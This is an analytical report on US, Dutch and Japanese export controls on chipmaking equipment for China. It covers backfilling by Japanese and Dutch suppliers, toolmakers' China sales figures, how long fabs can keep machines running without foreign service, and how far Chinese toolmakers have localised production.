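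A Japanese supplier also has to expect competition from Chinese toolmakers. An investor in YMTC, China's leading NAND maker, told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company used Chinese equipment where it could and looked to countries other than the United States only where it could not, which makes a Japanese supplier the second choice. The Chinese market has also become less attractive. According to figures in ACM Research's report, it accounted for about 36% of world spending on fab equipment in 2024, and Gartner's forecast implies 26% for 2026. China provided 39% of the five largest toolmakers' revenue in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, but some of the five acknowledged that they did not need the Chinese market for long-term growth.

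Factory capacity is another limit, and the AI boom has made it tighter. Gartner expected world spending on fab equipment to grow by 12% in 2026, after 11% in 2025. Lam told investors it was expanding its factories to meet strong demand, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. If Japanese factories are equally busy, building a machine for China would make a Korean or Taiwanese customer wait longer.

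If we assume that China buys each type of machine in proportion to its 36% share of spending in 2024, and buys American as often as the rest of the world does, the American dry etchers sold in China are worth roughly $3.9 billion a year, out of a world market of $18.5 billion. To replace them all, Japanese companies would have to make 73% more etchers. Non-American makers of implanters would have to almost triple their output. If only the machines going to advanced fabs had to be replaced, and these were a quarter of the total, which is also an assumption, the increases would be 18% for etchers and 47% for implanters. A company of Tokyo Electron's size could manage an 18% increase, even in a busy year. A small implanter maker would find 47% much harder, particularly since some implanter components have long lead times.

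American parts complicate even the easy replacements. US rules can apply to a foreign machine if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 10% or 25%. For some equipment, any such part is enough. A person in the industry told CSIS that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American components and advertising its machines as outside US authority, and thought the practice was widespread. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection machines, paid for CSIS's report. Both would benefit if Washington restrained their foreign rivals, and CSIS acknowledged that public data on lost market share were scarce. The account is still plausible, because avoiding American parts gives a supplier a selling point in China.

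Removing the parts takes time, though. ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary has already lost American suppliers because of the Entity List and has to find and qualify others. A Japanese company that chose to remove American parts would have to do the same, and a fab that already used the machine would want to test the changed version. An existing product with new pumps, valves or power supplies therefore falls between the two cases in the illustration. Some parts are too central to replace this way. SemiAnalysis noted in 2023 that ASML's light sources came from engineers in San Diego, at a company ASML had bought.

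South Korea could also backfill for American suppliers, and as of late 2024 it had no export controls like the American ones. It produced 3% of the equipment industry's worldwide value added in 2022, compared with Japan's 26%, according to estimates that CSIS quotes. SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary, sells wet etching and cleaning machines. PSK makes dry strippers, which remove leftover photoresist, but its share of that market fell by almost 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2024. Chinese fabs have Japanese alternatives for both kinds of machine, and Korean machines would not help much with metal films and optical inspection, where American equipment is hardest to replace. Korean spare parts, which helped SMIC keep its advanced fab running after October 2022, are probably more useful than finished machines. Samsung also has reason to be careful about what SEMES sells, because it has needed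 American permission to equip its own advanced fab in China.

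## What Dutch and Japanese suppliers have sold and withheld since 2023

Since 2023 the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of their most advanced chipmaking machines, but their suppliers have kept selling China most of the others. Dutch and Japanese sales to China rose steeply, as did American sales. Only a small part of the increase can have come from fabs buying Japanese machines in place of American ones, largely because most Chinese fabs could still buy American machines.

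### What the two governments adopted

In March 2023 Japan announced that exporters would need a licence for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* (2023), the list includes machines for deposition, etching, heat treatment and cleaning, machines that coat and inspect masks, and scanners that use argon fluoride light or better. It covers more steps than the American list of October 2022, which covered only deposition. The requirement applies to every destination, so Japan did not have to name China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings.

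The Dutch government had less freedom to act alone. EU countries normally base their export controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on weapons and goods with military uses. A member state can add its own controls for public security or human rights, and the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited both grounds when she announced new rules for deep ultraviolet scanners on 8 March 2023. She did not mention China either. CSIS thought both governments probably avoided naming China to make retaliation less likely, but China threatened to retaliate anyway.

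The Dutch rules then grew in three stages:

- In late 2023 the government restricted exports of the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, ASML's most advanced immersion scanners. The same rules cover a few deposition technologies.
- In September 2024 it took over from Washington the licensing of two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and 1980i.
- In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

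Washington had required licences for the two older scanners only for sales to advanced fabs, and ASML kept selling the 1980i to other Chinese fabs after the Dutch took over licensing. heise online's *Lithography systems*, an article on ASML's third-quarter 2025 results, still described a version of the 1980i as a machine ASML could sell in China.

In 2026 neither Europe nor Japan had taken clear steps to match the wider controls in the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, according to a summary of a *Nikkei Asia* report on the Vietnamese site index.vn.

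### Where the American rules go further

Japan and the Netherlands broadly matched the American limits that apply to China as a whole, but not those on particular companies and fabs (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, 2024). The table compares the rules as of October 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
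|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on all of China | Over three dozen types of machine needed only for advanced chips | EUV, the most advanced immersion scanners, some deposition and measuring machines | 23 types, with licences for every destination |
| Limits on named companies or advanced fabs | Licence for all American equipment | Some machines, for some buyers | Some machines, for some buyers |
| General-purpose equipment | Free, except for those companies and fabs | Mostly free | Mostly free |
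| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No equally broad rule | No equally broad rule |

The difference matters most for general-purpose equipment. SMIC's most advanced fab can no longer buy ordinary etchers from Lam Research, but it can generally buy them from Tokyo Electron if the machine is not on Japan's list and does not contain too much controlled American technology.

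In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule that could have stopped such sales. It covers machines that contain a chip made with American technology, as almost every complex machine does, but exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. An etcher that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan is exempt, while one built in Malaysia or South Korea may need an American licence.

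The new rule also affected American companies' foreign factories. Two months earlier, Patel and colleagues had reported that Lam could not ship a certain advanced etch chamber to China from the United States. It could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia, even to an advanced Chinese fab, as long as no "US person" took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

### What China bought

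The best figures on sales come from the House Select Committee, a bipartisan panel that asked the five largest toolmakers for data from 2022 to early 2025. ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together have an estimated 80 to 85% of the world market. The committee assumed that the companies' numbers were accurate and did not publish the underlying data. It added fiscal years that end in different months and converted euros and yen at fixed rates, so its totals are more reliable for large changes than for small ones.

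In fiscal 2024, China spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose by more than half, from about 25% to 39%. By these figures, their annual sales to China grew by about $15 billion in two years, while their sales to the rest of the world fell by about $9 billion.

The committee did not publish a full breakdown by company, but the available figures allow an approximate one. China provided 36% of ASML's €28.3 billion revenue in 2024, or about €10.2 billion. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to one group of Chinese customers, which was 21.3% of its sales to China, so its total sales there were about $5.8 billion. That leaves about $21 billion for the three American companies, more than half of the $38 billion.

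index.vn gives figures for 2025: nearly $19 billion for the three American companies, 29.1% of ASML's revenue and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's. ASML expected total sales of about €32.5 billion that year, according to GuruFocus' *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown*. For 2026, the company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales, as Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) puts the expected total at €44 billion to €45 billion.

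| Supplier | Period | Sales to China | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Fiscal 2022 | about $23 billion | about 25% |
| All five | Fiscal 2024 | $38 billion | 39% |
| Applied, Lam and KLA | Fiscal 2024 | about $21 billion | about 40% |
| Applied, Lam and KLA | Fiscal 2025 | nearly $19 billion | over 30% each |
| Tokyo Electron | Fiscal 2024 | about $5.8 billion | – |
| Tokyo Electron | 2025 | – | over 40% |
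| ASML | 2024 | about €10.2 billion | 36% |
| ASML | 2025 | about €9.5 billion | 29% |
| ASML | 2026 (forecast) | about €8.9 billion | about 20% |

(Figures with "about" are calculated from the sources above, except ASML's 20%, which is the company's own forecast.)

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted in October 2025 that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). China's share of ASML's sales has fallen a lot, but mainly because ASML is selling much more elsewhere, above all EUV scanners for the AI boom. In euros, the forecast for 2026 sales to China is only about 6% below 2025 and 13% below 2024. Tokyo Electron is benefiting from the same boom and forecast an 87% rise in operating profit, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth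 amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). A smaller Chinese share of its revenue therefore would not prove that Chinese fabs were buying less from it either.

China's share of ASML's sales varies so much between quarters that any single quarter is a poor guide. It rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In 2026, China's share of ASML's equipment sales was 14% in the second quarter and 23% in the third, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026). Those third-quarter sales were worth about €1.9 billion, roughly twice the second-quarter amount.

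Customs statistics are also misleading, because they record where a machine was shipped from, not who made it. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion. That is a small fraction of what American companies earned in China, even allowing for the servicing included in their revenue.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) compared the three American companies' equipment sales to China with all exports of such equipment from the United States. The two were almost equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports because the companies were shipping from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. People in the industry told CSIS that the companies had moved abroad partly to avoid export controls, which was legal, and that Chinese customers had more recently begun to insist on it. Some customers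 also wanted suppliers to remove all American citizens from the supply chain. Because the American customs figure leaves out equipment shipped from other countries, comparing it with China's imports from Japan (more than $42 billion between 2020 and 2025) and the Netherlands (about $35 billion) can't show who replaced whom.

### How much of the increase was backfilling

Chinese chipmakers had three possible reasons for buying more Dutch and Japanese machines: replacing American ones, stocking up before new controls arrived, and equipping more fabs for older chips.

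The House Select Committee offers the best evidence on replacement because it reported toolmakers' sales to "restricted" companies separately. These are companies on at least one of three American lists, along with their known affiliates. The lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List, a Treasury list that bars American investment, and a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. Only the Entity List restricts exports, so many sales to restricted companies needed no licence, and the committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

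In 2024, the three American companies sold $786 million of equipment to customers that were restricted at the time, about $1 billion (56%) less than in 2022. Over the same two years, ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such customers more than tripled, to $4.2 billion. (A note in the committee's report gives a 16% increase for the American companies, but the 56% fall agrees with the revenue percentages in the main text.)

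Backfilling can explain only a small part of the $15 billion increase in China's purchases from the five companies. ASML received $2.98 billion of the $4.2 billion, but it mostly sells scanners and so had little American business to take over. Even if every machine in Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion had replaced an American one, those sales would be only 8% of the increase. The true share must be lower, because Tokyo Electron also sells tracks, for which it has no significant American rival.

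Changes to the lists also exaggerate the growth. The Commerce Department added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so the committee would count a Japanese machine sold to YMTC after that date but might not count an identical one sold a month earlier. Part of the tripling could therefore have occurred without any additional sales. In early 2025, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies fell below their 2024 level but stayed above their 2022 level.

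Replacement may also have happened at companies outside the committee's category, or with machines from smaller Japanese makers. A broader estimate can be made from a remark quoted by Patel and colleagues. Gary Dickerson, Applied Materials' chief executive, said in 2024 that trade rules had shut the company out of more than 10% of the Chinese market. If that was true of all three American companies, they lost roughly $2.3 billion of sales that year, about 15% of the increase. Some of those orders would have gone to Chinese toolmakers, and some fabs would have bought nothing.

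### Stockpiles and fabs for older chips

CSIS thought stockpiling was the most likely explanation for the rise. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM International both told investors that Chinese chipmakers would soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they already had. CSIS inferred that many of the machines had not yet been installed. The following month, a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" in China.

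China bought 26% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled, while orders for the newer 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, according to the House Select Committee. Some buyers probably bought the 1980i because they could no longer get the newer models, but they also had reason to fear that it would be restricted next.

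Several toolmakers gave the committee a more innocent explanation. They said that customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, so the toolmakers began shipping orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. ASML said much the same in public. Sales outside China fell by about $9 billion, which makes this believable. The orders from 2021 cannot have been a response to the controls of October 2022, but they could still have been a precaution. CSIS cites reports that in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, YMTC began a campaign to rid itself of American suppliers, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time.

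Sales since 2024 count against stockpiling as the main cause. American companies' sales to China fell by about a tenth in 2025, and ASML's fell by less. They should have dropped sharply if Chinese fabs had mostly been stockpiling and then had enough stock. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, called the lower sales he expected in 2026 a return to normal and not a sign of stockpiling, according to GuruFocus. Chinese fabs may still be stockpiling, because another round of controls is always possible. The rebound in the third quarter of 2026 came while Congress was considering the MATCH Act, but ASML attributed China's strong demand to new fabs and expected it to last into 2027 and beyond.

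Fabs for older chips probably account for more of the lasting demand. Between 2022 and 2024, China's share of the dry scanners ASML sold rose from 36% to 64%. Advanced fabs use these less advanced machines too, but fabs for older chips depend on them much more. American companies also benefited. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said in 2023 that the company had restarted some older product lines and that its market share in China remained strong. CSIS concluded that the controls had changed what China bought more than how much it bought, with fewer machines for advanced chips and more for older ones.

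A fab that officially makes older chips may also help make advanced ones. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them automatically. One makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List. The other could import general-purpose machines freely because it officially makes older chips. Some machines bought for "older" fabs, including American machines, may therefore have been used to make advanced chips.

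### Why China needed little backfilling

Chinese companies often found it easier to buy an American machine through an unrestricted company than to qualify a Japanese one for production. Patel and colleagues estimated that a network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of that equipment came from American companies. The US government did not add several of the fabs to the Entity List until December 2024. Three of them, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five large toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

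Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, according to the House Select Committee. Over the same period, its sales to the larger group of companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that newer companies were taking the place of those Washington had just restricted. The timing fits that suspicion, but the figures don't show what the new customers used the machines for.

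Restricted companies could sometimes buy American machines directly. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22; the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The department approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and denied 5. The committee thought it very unlikely that the approved machines were of the advanced types, but general-purpose machines are the ones a Japanese supplier could most easily have provided instead.

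China kept buying American machines in bulk, while the Dutch and Japanese governments withheld some of their machines that were hardest to replace. China as a whole therefore never faced the situation Allen and Benson had imagined, in which American machines were gone and Dutch or Japanese companies were free to fill the gap. Its total purchases since 2023 are weak evidence of whether a year or two would have been enough to fill that gap. The experience of individual chipmakers that lost their American suppliers is more useful, though there is little public evidence about it.

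YMTC is the clearest case of an American company losing a customer. Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, said that its Chinese NAND customer, perhaps its largest customer, was strong in 2022 and "went away in '23", which fits YMTC. Tokyo Electron could keep selling to YMTC and counted it among its top Chinese customers, so it may well have taken over some of Lam's etching business there. But YMTC had spent the previous three years building partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese company AMEC, rather than Tokyo Electron, to win most of the business if American suppliers of simpler etchers had to leave China. They thought Tokyo Electron would inherit the market only for the low-temperature etchers used in the most advanced NAND, because no Chinese company had a competitive machine.

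The strongest sign of backfilling comes from PXW, a Huawei-linked maker of advanced logic chips in Shenzhen that Washington restricted in December 2022. PXW was among the top 30 Chinese customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron but of none of the three American companies. It would have bought ASML's scanners in any case. Tokyo Electron's machines may have replaced ones it would otherwise have bought from Applied Materials or Lam, although no public record shows which machines PXW bought. PXW may also have had some access to American equipment. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up across the street, was building its own fab and could import nearly all the American machines that PXW could not, because Pengjin was not on the Entity List.

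## How long installed machines run without foreign service and parts

Foreign companies also help China by maintaining the machines it already owns. This is the fastest kind of foreign help to take effect, because the fab has already qualified the machine and nobody has to design or build a new one. An engineer with the right part can often get a machine running again within days, while a replacement takes a year or more. Several Chinese fabs have lost this help just as quickly.

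### What service engineers do

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' fabs full time. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis in a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes the engineers' work as preventive maintenance, calibration and changing parts.

Much of the maintenance is replacing parts before they fail. The plasma in an etcher slowly erodes the inside of the chamber. A deposition machine coats its chamber walls as well as the wafer, and the film on the walls eventually starts to flake. Many of these machines hold the wafer with an electrostatic chuck, an electrically charged plate that also wears out. In a deep ultraviolet scanner, engineers regularly have to replace the excimer laser, which produces the light from a gas, and that light gradually damages the optics.

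Calibration matters most for scanners, which have to place each new pattern almost exactly on top of the last. The accuracy of this alignment is called overlay. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* explains that multipatterning makes alignment harder because every extra exposure is another chance of misalignment. A worn scanner may therefore still make 28 nm chips after it has become too inaccurate for 7 nm.

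The toolmaker's software helps engineers find faults and correct for drift as parts heat up and age. A machine keeps running without updates, but its engineers may take longer to find faults, and they miss any later improvements. Inspection machines are probably affected most because they depend heavily on software.

Scanners last a very long time with good support. ASML reports that about 95% of its older PAS 5500 machines, some 1,800 of them, are still in use, and credits its refurbishment programme for this. In 2025 ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades worldwide, a quarter of its sales.

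### After the American engineers left

Within a week of the October 2022 rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling staff out of the memory maker YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to machines there, SupplyChainBrain reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. YMTC also lost some of its own engineers, including Americans who had been key to its breakthroughs in memory, according to Benzinga's *Chinese Top Chipmaker Retaliates By Firing US Employees In Core Tech*, which summarises the *Financial Times*.

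Pan, Cao and Qu reported in *Tech war* that ASML stayed in China but stopped its American staff from serving Chinese customers. The rule applied to "US persons", so Dutch and Chinese engineers could keep serving them.

Tom's Hardware reported in *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* that YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the weeks before the cutoff, but thought that installing the new machines and replacing faulty components would be harder than buying the supplies. In December 2022 the market research firm TrendForce warned in *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* that YMTC might have to give up 3D NAND, its main product, by 2024 because American parts and technical support had become so hard to get.

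In 2023, YMTC was working with Chinese toolmakers to replace Lam's parts, including electrostatic chucks, and looking for foreign companies outside the United States to maintain its machines, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. One of the newspaper's sources called the effort a matter of life or death because yields would gradually fall without maintenance and parts. TechNode (2024) reported that by September 2024 YMTC had moved more of its production to Chinese machines but still relied on important machines from Lam and ASML.

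Lam's machines had therefore kept working for almost two years after Lam withdrew its support. YMTC may have obtained some American parts through intermediaries, and it has published no figures showing how far its yields fell. YMTC also still had help from ASML and Tokyo Electron, as did SMIC, which kept its advanced fab running partly with South Korean parts.

In October 2018 Washington barred exports to Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker that had built a $6 billion plant. Applied Materials' staff left the same day, and KLA and Lam recalled theirs, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). ASML withdrew its staff within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would stop by March 2019, about five months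 after the ban.

Jinhua's collapse is good evidence of what a cut-off does to a new fab, but weak evidence of how long an established one would last. Its machines did not have time to wear out. The company was running short of imported materials, and its Taiwanese partner UMC had called home more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent. Jinhua was also still at the pilot stage, making 5,000 usable wafers a month on the way to a planned 60,000. A fab that is still installing machines and tuning recipes depends on its suppliers every day, while YMTC and SMIC already had working processes and engineers who knew them.

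### What ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service

Both companies are still allowed to service their machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, including models they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk. The US government has been trying to change this since at least March 2024, when Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, asked allies to stop servicing "key components". At the time, Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict servicing machines that Chinese customers had already bought, according to Reuters' *US urges allies to ban companies from servicing key chip-making tools*.

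In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences to maintain and supply spare parts for its best immersion scanners in China expire at the end of the year (summarised in van Gerven, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, 2024). But ASML was still servicing machines in China in April 2026, according to *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. So the Dutch government must have renewed some of the licences or limited the plan.

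Outsiders cannot easily tell how much work the licences allow. In September 2024, Dutch members of parliament asked how many licences to supply parts for machines in China were in force and how many would expire that year. The following month, the trade minister declined to answer, according to the official record, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024). Tom's Hardware, reporting on a *Financial Times* investigation, says that ASML may do basic maintenance but may not make upgrades that improve a machine's performance beyond narrow limits.

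Some parts need no licence. The Dutch government said so after journalists found that ASML had sold a component to a Chinese military research institute in 2024, Techzine reported. A commentary in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips argued that the government lacks the people and expertise to check every component of a lithography machine.

### Would the machines stop within a year?

The MATCH Act would bring a full cut-off if Congress passed it, but it was still a bill in late November 2026, as Quell reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the affected machines would be unusable within a year, but does not give their reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* predicted in 2024 that some machines could become unusable the following year. CNAS also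 cites unnamed experts, who say only that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running.

The one-year estimate is right only if some essential part lasts a year or less and the fab can't stockpile it, make it or buy it elsewhere. Suppose every machine has one essential part that lasts a year, and the ages of those parts are spread evenly across the year when support ends. Without spares, some machines stop almost at once, the last stops after a year, and the average is six months. With one spare per machine, the average rises to 18 months and the last machine stops after two years.

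Chinese fabs have had plenty of time to stockpile spare parts, because Washington began publicly asking for a servicing ban more than two years ago. In mid-2024, their suppliers already thought they were well stocked.

ChinaTalk's main objection to the estimate is that local engineers would still be there if the foreign companies left, and the fabs could hire them at higher pay. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and the industry often uses subcontractors, who would be Chinese companies. This argument is good for routine work but weaker for difficult repairs, because ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere. Local engineers would also lose their employer's technical support, which may matter a great deal. According to one ASML job advertisement for a field engineer in China, the work requires access to technology under US export control.

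Parts are the harder problem, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. It expects some to come from Chinese manufacturers and others from unauthorised suppliers that have obtained leaked designs. That would work much better for some kinds of machine than for others.

### Etch and deposition machines

Most etch and deposition machines would probably keep running for years after a full cut-off, though with lower yields and more downtime. YMTC's experience with Lam's machines is the best evidence for this. Many of the parts that wear out are also fairly simple. Estevez said in 2024 that Washington did not want to stop suppliers from maintaining peripheral parts that Chinese companies could repair themselves, according to airfreight.news.

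A fab could also replace a machine it could not repair with a Chinese one. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etch and deposition machines at or near the standard advanced chips require, although they may process fewer wafers an hour. Chinese toolmakers could not replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines at once, but they would not have to if the machines failed gradually.

Tokyo Electron's tracks, the machines that handle photoresist, are a possible exception, because an advanced fab would struggle to find a foreign supplier outside Japan. A track that breaks down also stops the scanner connected to it. But tracks contain no lasers or precision lenses, so they should be much easier for Chinese engineers to repair than scanners.

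The repair records of YMTC and SMIC would largely show how long these machines can run without foreign service and parts. If Lam's etchers ran 90% of the time before October 2022 and 85% two years later, a cut-off by Tokyo Electron would be a minor problem. If the figure had fallen to 50%, fabs would need almost twice as many etchers to make the same number of chips.

### Lithography scanners

Scanners are much more vulnerable, and China uses ASML's machines to make all its advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. ChinaTalk thinks losing the scanners could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, though it expects Chinese fabs to cope fairly well otherwise. Chinese replacements would arrive slowly. China already has several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), but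 it plans to build only about five immersion scanners in 2026 and about 20 in 2027 (TrendForce, 2026).

With so many scanners, China also has a large supply of spare parts. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 identical scanners, each with 50 essential parts, and every part has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. Without spares, about 64% of the scanners (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would stop within the year. But a dismantled scanner provides one spare of each part. Across the 100 scanners, each type of part would fail twice on average, and the type that failed most often would, by chance, fail about six times. By taking apart six scanners, the chipmaker could keep nearly all the others running.

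The example assumes that parts fail at random and that the fab's engineers can fit and calibrate the spares. There is some evidence that they can. According to the *Financial Times* investigation described by Tom's Hardware, independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, have fitted wafer stages, optics and sensors to immersion scanners in China. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled abroad. But ASML still did basic maintenance in China at the time, so this doesn't prove that fabs could manage entirely without ASML.

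Dismantling scanners for parts would not help with lasers, because they wear out in every scanner. Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan usually supply the lasers for ASML's scanners. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether either company could still deliver lasers directly to Chinese fabs. If neither could, the fabs would need lasers from a Chinese company such as Beijing RSLaser. A slightly less stable laser might be good enough for older chips but not for 7 nm chips.

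The whole fleet would therefore probably not stop within a year, but a year is a reasonable guess for when advanced production would start to shrink noticeably. If fabs had enough lasers, they could use their most accurate scanners for advanced chips and the worn ones for older chips. Some advanced production could then plausibly continue for two to four years, with falling yields. If the fabs had few spare lasers and Chinese ones did not work well enough, the experts who expect a stop within about a year could be right.

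The most useful evidence would be overlay records from immersion scanners that had run for more than a year without ASML's help. These would show whether the scanners could still make 7 nm chips, which is a stricter test than whether they still worked. It would also help to know whether any Chinese fab already uses RSLaser's products in ASML scanners for volume production, and how many spare lasers Chinese fabs have.

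## How far Chinese toolmakers have replaced American equipment

Outside lithography, an estimate of decades already looks too long for replacing much of the equipment that American companies stopped selling to advanced Chinese fabs. Four years after the October 2022 US export rules, China's leading NAND maker, YMTC, is finishing a fab in which more than half the equipment is Chinese. But YMTC still imports its scanners and many of its inspection machines, and Chinese toolmakers have had access to foreign parts, so nobody has yet tested how long China would need entirely on its own.

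### Market shares and localisation rates

Chinese toolmakers are still small by world standards. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an update of CSET's data, puts their share of 2025 world sales at 12.6% in polishing, 10.2% in etching and cleaning, and 9.8% in deposition. In 2019 they had less than 3% in etching and cleaning and 2% in deposition. Their largest gain in 2025, 2.8 percentage points, came in ion implanters, where they had lost share over the previous five years. They gained 2.4 points in deposition.

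Chinese toolmakers have a much larger share of sales inside China than worldwide. The table compares CSET's figures for their world shares with the localisation rates in Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*.

| Equipment | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Localisation rate in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | over 30% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | over 30% |
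| Deposition | 9.8% | over 30% |
| Ion implantation | – | about 12% |
| Process control | – | about 12% |
| Photoresist processing (including tracks) | – | about 12% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | under 5% |

The two columns roughly agree. China bought about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025. If Chinese toolmakers sold everything at home, their 9.8% of world deposition sales would be about 26% of the Chinese market. The same calculation for polishing gives 34%. Chinese toolmakers therefore probably sell very little abroad.

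Across all types of equipment, Chinese machines accounted for about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment in 2025, but 35% of the machines in their fabs, according to figures from the Chinese research firm JW Insights reported in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026).

Prices explain much of the gap, because the most expensive machines, especially scanners, are nearly all foreign. If both rates covered the same machines, the average foreign machine would cost about 1.8 times as much as the average Chinese one: 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 1.8) ≈ 0.23.

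The 35% figure makes more sense as the Chinese share of machines that fabs installed during 2025 than as the share of all machines in the fabs. JW Insights had put the figure at 25% a year earlier. If the number of machines in Chinese fabs grew by a fifth during 2025, Chinese companies would have had to supply an implausible 85% of the new ones to raise their share of the total from 25% to 35%.

The localisation rate by value has risen quickly, but until recently foreign companies' sales in China did not fall. *욜그룹 “중국 장비 국산화율, 2030년 40% 육박”…CXMT·YMTC 증설이 견인* (박, 2026) reports that Yole Group's figure for the overall localisation rate rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025. Yole Group estimates that the Chinese market grew from $30 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period. Chinese toolmakers' sales at home therefore rose from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion, while foreign companies'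 sales rose from $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion, so each group took about half of the growth.

Chinese companies have since begun to take sales away from foreign ones. 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), which summarises a *Nikkei* report, says that Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai together sold 20% less in China in the year to March 2026 than in the year before. Their sales fell although the Chinese market hardly changed in size in 2025. American toolmakers also sold less in China that year.

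### What these figures leave out

All these rates treat 28 nm and 7 nm fabs the same, but most Chinese machines go to 28 nm fabs. CSIS wrote in late 2024 that Chinese companies sold almost exclusively to fabs for older chips and that their machines were far behind the best foreign ones. According to JW Insights figures cited by Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies supply roughly 50 to 60% of etchers for older nodes and more than 80% of machines that strip photoresist, but only 20 to 30% of thin-film deposition machines.

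Part of China's share also comes from an American company now under Chinese ownership. China and Japan tied for first in dry stripping in 2024, with 35% of world sales each, according to CSET. The leading supplier is Mattson Technology, a US-based company that the Chinese state investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. The US government would be unlikely to allow such a purchase now.

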